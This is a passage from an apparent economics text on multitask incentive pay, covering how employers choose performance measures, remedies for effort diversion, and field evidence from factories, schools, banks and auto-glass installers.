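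Car dealerships seem to choose measures roughly as the theory predicts. In 1999, Gibbs and colleagues mailed surveys to 1,203 dealerships and received at least one reply from 326. They asked managers how much each measure used to set their bonuses reflected their overall performance or factors outside their control, encouraged short-term focus or cooperation with other departments, and gave them a motive to manipulate it. Dealerships attached the largest bonus to the measure that did best on these points, and used further bonuses partly to make up for its weaknesses. A later version, *Performance Measure Properties* (2006), adds that firms deter manipulation with rewards they decide on afterwards, such as promotion or autonomy.

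The answers are the managers' own opinions, and because formulas and accounting methods varied so much, the researchers had to use the size of the bonus as a stand-in for incentive strength. The survey is better evidence of how dealers choose measures than of how well the measures work. But its questions are easy to ask, and an employer could put them to its own staff before raising a bonus.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

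According to *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2015), firms often pick a measure because it has moved with the value of the business in the past, but some measures become less informative later. A measure can also have a high correlation with value and still have poor congruity.

A measure and the goal can be correlated because both respond to the same outside events. Gibbons gives an example from Baker's work, in which a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price both follow the business cycle. Their correlation can be high even though earnings reflect only short-run actions and the stock price also reflects long-run ones. In an extreme case, the goal could depend only on one task and the measure only on another, with the same large shock added to both. While workers are on salary and their effort is steady, the correlation is perfect. A bonus based on the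 measure would then increase effort on the second task, which contributes nothing to the goal.

The other reason is that people who do one task well may also do the other well, as long as their pay doesn't favor one task. Suppose some teachers are more diligent than others, and each divides her effort equally between drill and discussion. Test scores then correlate perfectly with the full value of teaching across teachers. The measure still leaves out discussion, so *g* is (1, 0) and its squared cosine with *f* = (1, 1) is still one-half. The correlation depends on the equal division of effort, and a bonus for test scores would lead teachers to shift effort from discussion to drill.

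A weak correlation can also mislead. A measure with exactly the right weights but a lot of independent noise will correlate weakly with the goal, yet it's a perfect basis for pay if the agent doesn't mind risk.

A check should examine how the measure and the goal respond when the agent has a reason to raise the measure. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose comparing the correlation between the two before and after the organization starts rewarding agents on the measure, and treat a fall as a sign of gaming. A stable correlation doesn't rule out gaming, because the correlation may hardly change if all agents divert effort to the same extent or if the business cycle still drives most of the variation in both figures.

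### When a tilted measure is better

Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, argues that an employer may do best to choose a measure that departs from its own priorities and gives extra weight to the tasks the agent finds easy. The paper responds to Kerr's claim that it is folly to reward A while hoping for B.

Suppose a salesperson finds effort to win new customers four times as hard as effort on existing ones, though the firm values both equally. A dollar of incentive gets more extra work from her on existing accounts. If her performance measure is noisy and she dislikes risk, the firm has to limit her incentives, and it gets more work for the same risk to her by tilting them toward existing accounts.

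When *rs* = 2 and every measure has |*g*|² = 2, the congruent measure, with weights (1, 1) on new and existing customers, captures 38 percent of the attainable surplus. The best measure has weights of about (0.53, 1.31) and captures 44 percent. Without noise, the congruent measure would capture all of the surplus and the unequally weighted one 93 percent, so unequal weighting helps only because of the risk. As the harder task becomes harder still, its weight in the best measure shrinks toward zero, even if it produces most of the benefit.

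Interaction between tasks can have a similar effect. In an example by Budde, only the first task has value, but doing the second makes the first easier. One measure records the first task alone, and the other records the sum of the two with twice the error variance. The second measure scores only one-half by the simple cosine rule, but it gives the larger surplus once the agent's risk aversion exceeds 2 in the example's units. The first measure produces the best mix of the two tasks, while the second gets more effort from the agent for the risk it imposes. If she is risk averse enough, the extra effort outweighs the poorer mix. Budde concludes that one should check the angle between the efforts the measure produces and the best possible efforts. That angle equals the one between *g* and *f* only in special cases, such as when all tasks are independent and equally costly.

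Schnedler's argument therefore applies only when the measure is noisy, the agent is risk-averse, and the tasks differ in cost or affect one another. Schnedler also compares measures with the same ratio of |*g*|² to noise, so the employer can't make the measure more sensitive to one task without making it less sensitive to another. If a measure with the right weights and much less noise were available at the same cost, the employer should generally use it instead.

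The argument doesn't justify most of Kerr's cases. When tasks are independent, the best weight on a task is proportional to its value and also depends on how hard it is, so a worthless task gets no weight however easy it is. The insurance clerks who overpaid claims to avoid complaints were not doing an easy and useful part of their job, and neither were the Sears mechanics who sold unneeded repairs.

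An employer who wants to deliberately tilt a measure also has to know how hard the agent finds each task. Schnedler (2006) acknowledges in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* that the agent usually knows this better than the employer and has reasons to misstate it.

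## Choosing between weaker pay and other remedies

Weak incentive pay for the measured task protects effort on the unmeasured one, but the employer gets less measured work. The home contractor on a fixed price works carefully, but only for as many hours as he is content to work without extra pay. If the homeowner had another way to secure careful work, she could pay him to work longer. Holmström argues in his Nobel lecture that firms have many more such ways than markets do. An employer can assign tasks, set rules and choose whom to promote, while a buyer in a market has to rely mostly on the price.

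An employer should start by asking whether one person has to do both tasks.

### Separating the tasks

Suppose drill and discussion are perfect substitutes in the earlier teacher example (*k* = 1), and a school with two teachers needs both tasks done. If each teacher does both, any bonus for test scores makes them drop discussion, so the school pays fixed salaries. The joint surplus is then 1.50 per teacher, or 3.00 in all. If one teacher only drills and the other only leads discussions, the school can pay the first at the one-task rate of 0.80 and the second a fixed salary. The first then produces a surplus of 1.90 and the second 1.50, for a total of 3.40.

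Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result for two identical workers and a large number of small tasks. The best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other worker the rest. The first worker gets stronger incentives and works harder. The employer ranks the tasks by the noise in each measure, adjusted for how strongly the measure responds to effort and divided by the time the task needs. A noisy measure therefore matters less for a task that fills most of the day than for one that takes ten minutes.

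In the same model, two people should never share responsibility for a task. Both would need pay based on the task's result, so both would bear the risk in it, and the employer would have to compensate them both for that risk. Holmström sees a similar problem in job rotation when results arrive late, since the first worker's pay then has to depend partly on what happens during her successor's shift. But rotation also helps the employer learn how hard the job is, and so judge both people.

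These results assume that an hour of work is equally tiring whatever the worker spends it on. In the teacher example with *k* = 0.5, switching tasks brings some relief. Two teachers who each do both tasks at the best rate then produce a surplus of 4.28, compared with 3.40 for two specialists. Specialists do better only when *k* is above about 0.81.

Some tasks can't be separated. A machine operator decides how fast and how carefully to work in the same movements, so a factory can't assign speed to one person and care to another. Holmström and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates the employer's freedom to group tasks. Schools can separate some tasks more easily than others. Holmström mentions a proposal by the economist Derek Neal to give more of the teaching of soft skills to specialists whom the school would not hold responsible for narrow test results. A school could do this with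 debating, but it would find it much harder to separate teaching fractions from making pupils curious about them.

### Limiting competing activities

If one person has to do the whole job, the employer can still remove other activities that compete for her time. Holmstrom and Milgrom study private activities during working hours, such as personal phone calls. They assume that a firm can ban an activity more easily than it can limit the time spent on it. An office can enforce a ban on personal calls, but it can hardly enforce a limit of 2 percent of the day.

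Banning a worker's private business costs the firm money, because a worker who values the business will accept lower pay to keep it. The firm should therefore ban it only if her time is worth more in the firm's work. Suppose an hour of that work is worth $40 to the firm. Her private business is worth $60 an hour to her at first, and its value falls steadily as she does more of it. She continues until another hour is worth only what she could earn in commission.

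If her commission is $30 an hour, she works on her private business until another hour of it is worth only $30. Her private time is then worth $45 an hour on average, so the firm should allow it. If her commission is $10 an hour, she spends longer on private business and the average falls to $35, so the firm should ban it. The dividing line in this example is a commission of $20 an hour.

Since poor measurement leads to a low commission, the firm should restrict outside activities most where inside work is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom than an official on a fixed wage, because the official's pay gives her no incentive to choose inside work over outside activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a response to the difficulty of measuring work. They also predict that people who work from home will depend more on performance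 pay, though their only evidence is casual observation.

The value of a private activity is a poor guide to whether the firm should ban it. The firm may be right to exclude one activity and allow another that is worth less at any given number of hours, if the worker would continue the first long after the firm has a better use for her time.

Rules against outside work help by keeping an operator's time available to the firm, which can then direct it if she is on a fixed wage. They can't specify how she should balance speed and care, and they can discourage initiative, which Holmström acknowledges as the usual complaint about bureaucracy.

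### Changing who owns the asset

Some unmeasured work raises the value of an asset, such as a machine or a customer base. Accounts seldom record these changes in value, but the owner gains or loses by them. A worker who owns the asset therefore has a reason to look after it even though nobody measures that work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 2 compares an employee, who uses the firm's asset, with an independent contractor, who uses his own. Each divides his attention between current output, which the firm measures with some error, and the upkeep of the asset, which it can't measure. The proposition assumes the business needs both output and upkeep.

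An employee should then get a fixed wage, for the same reason the home contractor should. An independent contractor needs a strong incentive for output, because otherwise he would spend too much time improving his asset and too little producing for the firm.

The contractor also bears more risk than the employee, because his income varies with the value of the asset and with errors in measuring output, while the employee's wage is fixed. Having the agent own the asset is therefore better if he is not too risk averse, the asset's value is fairly steady, and the firm can measure output well. More noise or more risk aversion can shift the best choice from contracting to employment, but not from employment to contracting.

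This gives an explanation for the puzzle of the fast-food stores. A franchisee has a claim on the long-term value of her store, so she would lose by running it down to raise this month's sales. A salaried manager has no such claim, so a franchisee's commission would tempt him to run his store down. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the same reasoning may explain why a magazine pays freelance writers by the word and its own reporters a salary.

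They find further support in research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on the electronic components industry. Firms employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an employed sales force was how difficult managers thought it was to measure one person's sales, for example because people sold in teams. Anderson also found more employed salespeople where work other than selling, such as promoting new products, mattered more. The representatives earned only commission and could sell for other manufacturers, while the employees earned fixed wages and could not.

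The pattern fits Proposition 2 if salespeople build customer goodwill that belongs to the firm when it employs them. But it fits the argument about outside activities just as well, because a firm may employ salespeople to stop them from selling rival products. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer both explanations, and the evidence they cite doesn't favor either.

Ownership helps only when the unmeasured work creates something the agent can own. A teacher, for example, can't own or sell her pupils' curiosity.

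### Making workers responsible for faults

If poor quality soon becomes visible, an employer can tie pay closely to quantity and charge workers for bad work. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, describes how the auto-glass company Safelite Glass Corporation did this. In 1994 and 1995 it replaced its installers' hourly wages with an average of about $20 per window, and guaranteed them roughly $11 an hour if their piece-rate earnings fell short.

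At Safelite, an installer whose windshield broke because of a faulty installation had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he could take on any paid work. The company also used peer pressure. When a customer reported a defect, it assigned the unpaid repair at random to someone in the shop responsible. Everyone there knew who had done the original job, and if a colleague made too many mistakes, they pressed him to improve or leave.

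Such a charge works if it costs the worker more than he gains by rushing. Suppose an installer saves half an hour by being careless, worth about $4 at the piece rate, but raises the chance of breakage by ten percentage points. If a replacement costs him $120 in glass and unpaid time, carelessness costs him $12 on average, and he has no reason to rush. If the company could trace only one fault in five to the installer responsible, the average cost would drop to $2.40 and rushing would pay. These figures are invented, apart from the piece rate, but they show how much the charge's effect depends on tracing faults.

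Lazear had monthly records for 3,707 installers over 19 months. Average output rose from 2.69 windows a day under hourly wages to 3.23 under piece rates. After allowing for differences between months and years, he estimated the gain at 36 percent. That figure is a change in the logarithm of output, equivalent to an increase of about 43 percent, which is close to the 44 percent in the later version of the study.

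When he compared each installer before and after the change, he found a gain of 20 percent. Incentives thus account for about five-ninths of the 36 percent gain. Part of the rest comes from selection, because piece rates attract fast workers and give them a reason to stay. After the change, turnover rose in every group except the most productive. But selection explains less than the remaining four-ninths if Safelite moved its best installers to piece rates first.

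The average installer's pay rose by 9.6 percent, and Safelite's labor cost per window fell from about $44 to $35. Safelite counted each person's installations with a computer system it had bought for other purposes, including inventory control.

Lazear warns that the study shows that the choice of pay scheme matters but does not show that piece rates are good in general. He calls Safelite a single case that is especially well suited to piece rates. The 1996 paper gives no defect rates from before and after the change, so it can't show how well the company's rules protected quality.

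Wells Fargo had no comparable protection. Its branch managers had strong incentives to sell additional products, and some opened accounts customers had not asked for. According to Holmström, each account cost the customer an estimated $2.50, so few people had much reason to notice. The bank eventually paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees were fired or resigned. A worker's liability is also too small to cover the damage from a rare disaster. Holmström thinks pressure for exploration results probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and no exploration team could have paid for that damage.

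### Using judgment instead of a formula

A supervisor may recognize good work that no formula can measure. A head teacher, for example, can sit in on lessons and form an opinion of how curious the pupils are. She couldn't prove that opinion to a court, so a contract can't tie pay to it. The school can only promise to reward what it judges to be good work, through discretionary bonuses, promotion or continued employment.

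*Low-powered incentives* (1999) studies firms that pay a fixed wage and dismiss only workers they judge unsatisfactory. This arrangement can be efficient in simple workplaces. It also works surprisingly well when workers depend heavily on one another and differ in ways the firm can't observe.

A firm can refuse to pay a discretionary bonus. Its only reason to pay is the value of its continuing relationship with the worker, so economists call such arrangements relational contracts. Suppose the firm has promised $10,000 and would lose the worker's trust, worth $1,500 a year, if it refused to pay. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that loss is worth $15,000 today, so the firm pays. If the trust were worth only $800 a year, the loss would be $8,000 and the firm would gain by breaking its promise.

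A firm that is about to close, or expects to replace its staff soon, can't credibly promise discretionary bonuses. A good pay formula can also weaken such a promise, because a firm that could switch to the formula after breaking its word would have less to lose.

A supervisor's judgment can also lead to favoritism, and workers may put their effort into being liked. Holmström says the wish to impress superiors can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary, but it can also cause wasteful pandering and lobbying. Firms can limit this by restricting access to senior managers or basing raises and promotions on seniority, though either measure weakens the reward for good work.

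Effort diversion can also happen when supervisors judge performance, because some work is more visible to them than other work. Like Ridgway, Holmström notes that a measure can affect behavior even when pay doesn't depend on it. An employer who removes a sales bonus but still displays everyone's sales on the wall may not weaken the incentive much. Experiments comparing subjective with objective pay can help show how serious these problems are in practice.

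### Hiding or varying the measure

If an employer can measure every important task but can't afford to do so all the time, or knows that workers will concentrate on whichever task they find easiest, it can keep them uncertain about which task will count toward their pay. The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer have analyzed this remedy for the case where only the worker knows which task is easier.

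Suppose a teacher has time to produce either 11 units of progress in algebra or 10 in geometry, or 5.5 and 5 if she divides her time equally. The school wants progress in both subjects. If it pays $50 per unit in either one, she earns $550 by teaching only algebra and $525 by dividing her time, so she drops geometry.

Now suppose the school pays $100 per unit in one subject only, and chooses the subject at random after the teaching is over. If the teacher teaches only algebra, she has an equal chance of earning $1,100 or nothing. If she divides her time, she earns either $550 or $500. The averages are still $550 and $525, but a teacher who dislikes risk will give up $25 on average to avoid an even chance of earning nothing.

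The scheme works only if the teacher dislikes risk; otherwise she would still teach only algebra. The same risk aversion makes strong incentives costly elsewhere, and here the school has to compensate her for the uncertainty that remains. Holmström points out that random pay is usually a waste in the one-task model, because the employer could replace the gamble with a cheaper fixed payment that the agent likes equally well. Random pay can be worth its cost only when it improves how the agent divides effort between tasks.

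Choosing at random which subject to test also requires that the school be able to measure each subject. A lottery between two tests gives teachers no added reason to foster pupils' curiosity if neither test measures it. If the choice follows a pattern, teachers will learn to predict it.

### Combining the remedies

A firm that adopts one of these remedies may have to change other things too. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1994), in *The Firm as an Incentive System*, argue that strong performance incentives, worker ownership of assets and freedom from direct controls are complementary, meaning that each is more useful when the others are present. The three should therefore tend to appear together.

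An invented example with two of these instruments shows why. Let *t* units of attention to sales be worth 2*t* − *t*², and *t* units of upkeep be worth the same. A worker's private cost of *T* units in total is *T*²/2 − *T*, so he is content to do one unit without a reward. The firm measures sales perfectly. The joint surplus, before any cost of risk, is then:

| | No commission on sales | Full commission on sales |
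|---|---|---|
| Firm owns the asset | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Worker owns the asset | 1.50 | 2.25 |

An employee on a fixed wage divides one unit of work equally between sales and upkeep. If he earns a commission, he spends the whole unit on sales. A worker who owns the asset but earns no commission spends it all on upkeep. If he owns the asset and earns a commission, he does 1.5 units of work and again divides them equally.

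A firm that starts with salaried employees and copies only the commission from a successful franchise would see the surplus fall from 2.00 to 1.50. Copying only the ownership would reduce it by the same amount. Changing both raises it to 2.25, provided the added risk costs the worker less than 0.25. A firm that tries one change at a time and gives up when results get worse would never find the better arrangement.

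The sales-force evidence fits this argument, since firms that paid commissions also tended to let their salespeople sell for other manufacturers. But those firms chose their own arrangements, so the evidence can't show how much a firm would lose by changing only one part.

Holmström's view of incentives inside firms changed over his career. As a young planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, he proposed that factories pay for the funds they borrowed, at a price set partly by a market-like process. He now calls attempts to bring the market inside the firm generally misguided, and thinks firms typically do best to avoid high-powered incentives. He recognizes exceptions such as Safelite and Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment that uses piece rates successfully. Both companies had to make several matching organizational changes when they introduced piece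 rates.

An employer can use the following table to narrow the choice. More than one row may apply, and weak pay for the measured task is often part of the answer even when another remedy helps.

| Feature of the job | Remedy to consider | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Different people can do the measured and unmeasured tasks | Separate the tasks and pay strongly only for the measured one | Loses variety and any help that one task gives the other |
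| Outside activities compete for time, and inside work is hard to measure | Restrict those activities and keep pay weak | Workers lose something they value and may show less initiative |
| The unmeasured work builds an asset the worker could own, and output is easy to measure | Let the worker own the asset and pay a high commission | The worker bears changes in the asset's value |
| Faults appear quickly and the employer can trace them | Pay for quantity and charge workers for faults | Does not deter hidden faults or rare disasters |
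| A supervisor can judge the work, and both sides expect to stay | Use discretionary rewards | Favoritism, pandering and broken promises |
| The employer can measure each task, but workers favor the easy ones | Keep them uncertain about which task will count | Adds risk and leaves out anything no test records |
| None of these applies, and people do the unmeasured task without a reward | Pay weakly or not at all for the measured task | Less measured work |
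| None of these applies, and nobody does the unmeasured task anyway | Pay strongly for the measured task | The unmeasured task remains undone |

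## Finding out whether effort is being diverted

Most of the remedies in the previous section have drawbacks, so an employer should first check that a bonus is drawing effort away from unmeasured work. As in the dispute over test-based pay for teachers, a rise in the rewarded figures can't show whether this is happening.

### What a valid test needs

The employer needs a separate measure of the neglected work that doesn't affect anyone's pay. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) cites an estimate by Daniel Koretz from a Kentucky program that rewarded teachers for test results. Scores on the rewarded test rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, but scores on another test, which carried no rewards, rose much less. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a middle-ranked pupil past about four in every hundred others.

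Workers' own reports are a poor substitute for such a measure. Glewwe and colleagues studied a prize program for teachers in Kenya. Of the teachers they interviewed, 75 percent said they had set more homework because of the program, but pupils in those schools reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere.

People may also keep up unpaid work while they think a manager is watching it. A test therefore works best if the workers don't know about the extra measure. The employer also has to keep the results out of decisions about pay and promotion, or the measure will become another target.

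A comparison group is just as important. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested a production bonus on 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China. After a period on their usual pay, the workers had one round with the bonus and one without it, each lasting about a day. Half of them, chosen at random, had the bonus first. Before the round without a bonus, each worker received a letter that only encouraged her to work hard.

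Output per hour was 25.6 percent higher in the bonus round than in the starting period, but it also rose by 9.4 percent when workers received only the encouraging letter, so the bonus itself added 16.2 percent. A manager who compared only before and after would credit the bonus with the whole increase. The same comparison would understate the increase in defects. The estimated defect rate in the bonus round was 61.3 percent above the starting period but 72.4 percent above the round without a bonus, although the slight improvement in quality after the encouraging letter could be due to chance.

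Over a year or more, other changes can hide diversion altogether. Suppose a district introduces a test bonus in half its schools in the same year that it cuts class sizes in all of them. Essay marks, which don't count toward the bonus, rise from 50 to 54 in the bonus schools and from 50 to 57 in the others. The bonus schools improved by four points, but they would probably have improved by seven without the bonus. If the district chose the bonus schools at random, and there are enough schools, other differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

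The test must also last long enough for delayed harm to appear. A bad loan looks like a good one until the borrower stops paying. In the second year of the Kenyan program, the schools with prizes were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula used to award the prizes. In the year after the program ended, they were only 0.03 ahead.

Small tests can miss real harm. In the Chinese factories, workers made 1.2 percent of possible mistakes in the round without a bonus and 1.6 percent in the bonus round. An inspector would have to check for about 13,500 possible mistakes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 5 percent significance level, and for more if mistakes tend to come in runs. The factories' own inspectors sampled at most 5 percent of output and didn't record who had made each item.

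### Cases where unpaid work suffered

The factory study comes closest to the setting of the 1991 model. The workers packed clocks and alarms or did simple assembly, and they knew managers recorded how much each person produced but could not trace defects to individuals. Hong and colleagues hired inspectors who checked every item in a separate room or after the workers had gone home. Workers earned the bonus for each unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24 percent above usual output. The bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay.

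The estimated 72.4 percent increase in the defect rate needs careful interpretation. It comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, and about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added a tiny number to every record, which gives great weight to a change from no defects to a few. They report that the size of this number doesn't affect their results, and that the defect rate itself shows the same pattern. But the plain averages of 1.2 and 1.6 percent differ by only a third, and a gap that large would arise about 6 percent of the time if the bonus had no effect. The averages are also limited because they pool very different jobs.

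According to Hong and colleagues, output net of defects still went up. If each item allows one possible mistake, the plain averages imply that workers who would produce 100 items and 1.2 mistakes without the bonus would produce about 116 items and 1.9 mistakes with it. The extra mistakes would cancel the value of the extra items only if a mistake cost about 25 times as much as an item was worth. A mistake might cost that much in brake parts, but probably not in alarm clocks. The bonus may still not have been profitable, because it was expensive and the researchers did not study profits.

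Banks face a similar trade-off, but the effects take longer to appear. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) studied a controlled experiment in which a bank rewarded loan officers for the volume of loans they made. The officers made 31 percent more loans, the loans were 15 percent larger, and the default rate rose by 24 percent.

After the bank began paying loan officers for volume, the loans they approved looked no worse on paper than before. Officers gave more weight to hard information, meaning facts anyone could check in the file, and the bank's statistical model could no longer predict defaults. This suggests that officers had previously used judgment to turn down some applicants whose figures looked acceptable, and did so less under the new pay scheme.

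But volume pay also brought in new applicants, who may have been riskier in ways the files didn't show. If the bank's original loans kept their old default rate, the additional ones would have to default about twice as often to explain the whole increase. That is quite possible, so some of the rise may come from worse applicants rather than less careful officers.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper dealt with this problem by assigning different pay schemes to loan officers who assessed real applications but did not have to find the applicants. They collected 14,675 lending decisions. Officers who earned a bonus for volume approved a larger share of applications than those whose pay depended on loan quality. Rewards for repayment also led officers to put more effort into screening.

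A 1999 reform in Quebec provides a test in the opposite direction, because it weakened an existing incentive. It let physicians replace their full fee for each service with a fixed daily payment and a reduced fee for each service. In *Physicians' multitasking and incentives*, Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008) combined administrative records with a survey that followed physicians over time. They found that the reform led physicians who switched to spend 3.81 percent more time on each service and 7.9 percent more time on teaching and administration, for which the old system had paid nothing.

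This is what the theory predicts for substitutes when α falls. However, the new system was optional, and physicians who already planned to teach more had a stronger reason to choose it. The extra time per service is also hard to interpret, because some of it may have gone into better care and some into working more slowly.

Whether pay depends on a formula or a supervisor's judgment also matters. In *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, Brown and Andrabi (2022) ran a randomized trial in 230 Pakistani schools, comparing pay for test scores, pay based on a manager's evaluation, and pay unrelated to performance. Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by similar amounts, but pupils did worse on other outcomes when their teachers were paid for test scores than when pay depended on a manager's evaluation.

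That comparison doesn't show that pupils would have done better under plain salaries. The evidence on what teachers did bears more directly on effort diversion. Another version of the study, Andrabi and Brown's *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (2022), reports that teaching quality fell under test-score pay, while attendance rose under managers' evaluations. The researchers use variation within each scheme to attribute most of these effects to noise and distortion in the contracts, the two properties Baker's model uses to describe a measure.

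The result supports discretionary pay as a remedy where managers can watch the work. In these schools, pay based on managers' evaluations raised test scores about as much as the formula did, despite any favoritism.

### Narrow gains in Kenya and broader ones in India

The Kenyan program is less clear evidence of diversion than it may seem. It offered teachers in 50 schools prizes such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary. Glewwe and colleagues compared these schools with 50 similar ones, with participation assigned at random. The prizes depended on a school's average marks in district exams over two years, and pupils who missed an exam received a very low mark.

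About two-thirds of the second-year gain on the prize formula came from getting more enrolled pupils to sit the exams. Exam participation rose by seven percentage points, but the number of children dropping out of school did not fall. Marks among those who sat the exams rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, though the evidence for this is fairly weak.

A charity also gave the pupils a separate exam that didn't count toward the prizes and consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions. The prizes had no detectable effect on marks on this exam, but pupils in the prize schools did relatively better on its few hard multiple-choice questions, apparently because their teachers had told them not to leave any blank. Headmasters reported more test preparation sessions. The prizes did not change teacher absence, which was about a fifth of the time.

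Teachers found narrow ways to win the prizes, but Glewwe and colleagues detected no fall in anything else they measured. Their estimate for the separate exam is close to zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.14 to +0.11 standard deviations. The study therefore could not rule out a moderate improvement or a loss of 0.14, which would be nearly two-thirds as large as the gain on the prize formula.

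Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found broader gains in a randomized trial in government-run rural primary schools in Andhra Pradesh, India. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They did better on both mechanical questions and questions that tested understanding, and they improved in subjects for which teachers earned no bonus. Muralidharan and Sundararaman take these gains as a sign of real learning.

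Glewwe and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that some of the Indian questions were multiple choice, so test-taking skills could have helped pupils in the unrewarded subjects. As in Kenya, the Indian teachers held more exam preparation sessions but were absent just as often.

Glewwe and colleagues also suggest that weak prizes for a whole school may encourage low-effort tactics, while stronger bonuses for individual teachers may encourage better teaching. But in the Indian trial, group and individual bonuses did equally well in the first year, and individual bonuses did better only in the second. Sharing the reward is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for Kenya's narrower gains.

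Pupils can improve in a subject that carries no bonus even if their teachers put less effort into it. A child who reads better, for example, may get more out of a science lesson that the teacher spent less time preparing. The Indian results are good evidence that the bonus didn't harm pupils in the subjects tested, but weaker evidence about where teachers put their effort. To find out about effort, an employer has to observe how people use their time as well as what they produce.

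### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that people neglect unpaid work more when nobody can connect the result with them. Hossain and List had earlier tested a quantity bonus in one of the same Chinese factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Chetty, Saez and Sándor paid academic referees to submit their reports to a journal on time. The referees submitted sooner. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

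The factory experiment was deliberately designed to hide quality, while Safelite could trace a broken windshield to its installer. A bonus that was harmless in one workplace could do damage in the other. An employer that can't afford to reward quality may still be able to record who did the work. Hong and colleagues recommend observing the unrewarded part of a job and perhaps publicizing the results.

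A piece rate may even make workers think that someone is checking their work. Hong and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Al-Ubaydli, Anderson, Gneezy and List in which workers on piece rates did better-quality work than workers on a flat wage. Temporary workers know little about an employer's habits, so they may take a piece rate as a sign of close inspection. This effect would probably fade as they learned how often anyone checked.

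How hard people were already working also matters. In the factories that normally paid a flat wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0 percent and the estimated defect rate by 97.0 percent. In those that already paid by the piece, output rose by only 3.7 percent, and the change in defects was not statistically significant. The piece-rate workers may have had little room to speed up.

The simplest multitask model doesn't predict this difference. With a cost function like the one in the teacher example, an extra unit of reward has the same effect whatever the worker already earns per unit, as long as she does some of both tasks. Hong and colleagues get a smaller effect for piece-rate workers by assuming that additional effort becomes harder at an increasing rate, and that this increase is sufficiently steeper for quantity than for quality.

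The comparison has two weaknesses. The factories chose their own pay systems, so their workers may have differed in other ways. And if the defect rate rose in the same proportion to output as it did among the flat-wage workers, a 3.7 percent increase in output would raise it by only about 12 percent, which is much harder to detect than a 97 percent increase.

In Kenya, teachers' spare time may have limited the harm. They usually held preparation sessions in the evenings, on weekends and during vacations, so they could add sessions without taking time from lessons. If a teacher was making little effort in her ordinary lessons, the prizes also had little effort to divert.

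When the two tasks compete, an experiment that measures effort on both can also help the employer set the bonus. The fall in effort on the task without a bonus, divided by the rise in effort on the task with one, gives the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ in the rule for the best α.

In the earlier teacher example, the best rate raised drill by 0.56 units and lowered discussion by 0.28. An employer could calculate this ratio as one-half without knowing anything about the teacher's private costs, but would still have to decide what discussion was worth.

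Studies also differ in length. Each factory session lasted about three days, which was long enough to detect defects but not to see customers return faulty clocks or managers tighten inspections. A longer experiment might have found more harm as workers learned which shortcuts were safe, or less if they had begun to worry about complaints.

Finally, some studies find no diversion because the incentive didn't change what people did. Hong and colleagues mention research by Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, who found that performance pay in American health plans had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded parts of care. If people don't respond to a reward, it can't draw their effort away from other work, so such a result neither supports nor contradicts the theory.

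### What would count against the theory

These explanations make the theory untestable if a researcher chooses among them after seeing the results. The researcher can call the tasks substitutes if unpaid work falls and complements if it rises. If it stays the same, the researcher can say that the tasks don't interact or that workers feared inspection.

The remedy is to establish beforehand that the theory's conditions hold. Suppose salaried workers already do the unmeasured task with some care, managers can't trace its quality to anyone, and other evidence shows that more effort on one task makes the other harder. Suppose also that a bonus then raises measured output substantially. If a large study with secret inspections found no fall in effort on the unmeasured task, and other studies found the same in similar workplaces, the theory would be wrong about the kind of job for which Holmstrom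 and Milgrom designed it.

The factory experiment could have produced such a result. Workers who received only the encouraging letter produced more without making significantly more mistakes, but defects rose after the bonus was introduced. The researchers attribute the rise to a shift in effort, and the letter's effect makes it harder to blame speed alone. Speed could still be the cause, because the bonus raised output more than the letter did, and mistakes might become common only at the higher speed.

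The model also predicts that raising the reward for either drill or discussion by one unit changes effort on the other by the same amount, −*C*₁₂/(*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²), whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. At *k* = 0.5 in the teacher example, an extra $100 per unit of either task reduces effort on the other by about 0.067 units.

To test this, researchers could randomly assign teachers to a small bonus for drill, an equally small bonus for discussion, or no bonus, and measure effort on both tasks in every group. If the drill bonus reduced discussion while the discussion bonus increased drill, no cost function in the model could account for both results. The test requires that teachers do some of each task and learn nothing new from the bonuses about what the school values. It also requires measuring discussion well enough to pay for it during the experiment, which schools usually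 can't do. The test is more promising in factories, where inspectors can count both items and defects.

Evidence that people shift their effort supports only part of the 1991 argument. Holmstrom and Milgrom also claim that employers do better with weaker incentives when the lost work is valuable enough, and testing that requires evidence on profits and contracts. Hong and colleagues know of very few studies of how multitasking affects contracts. They mention an experiment by Manthei and Sliwka at a retail bank, where using objective performance measures raised profits even though the employees had several tasks.

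## Keeping pay incentives weak when rivals bid for the same workers

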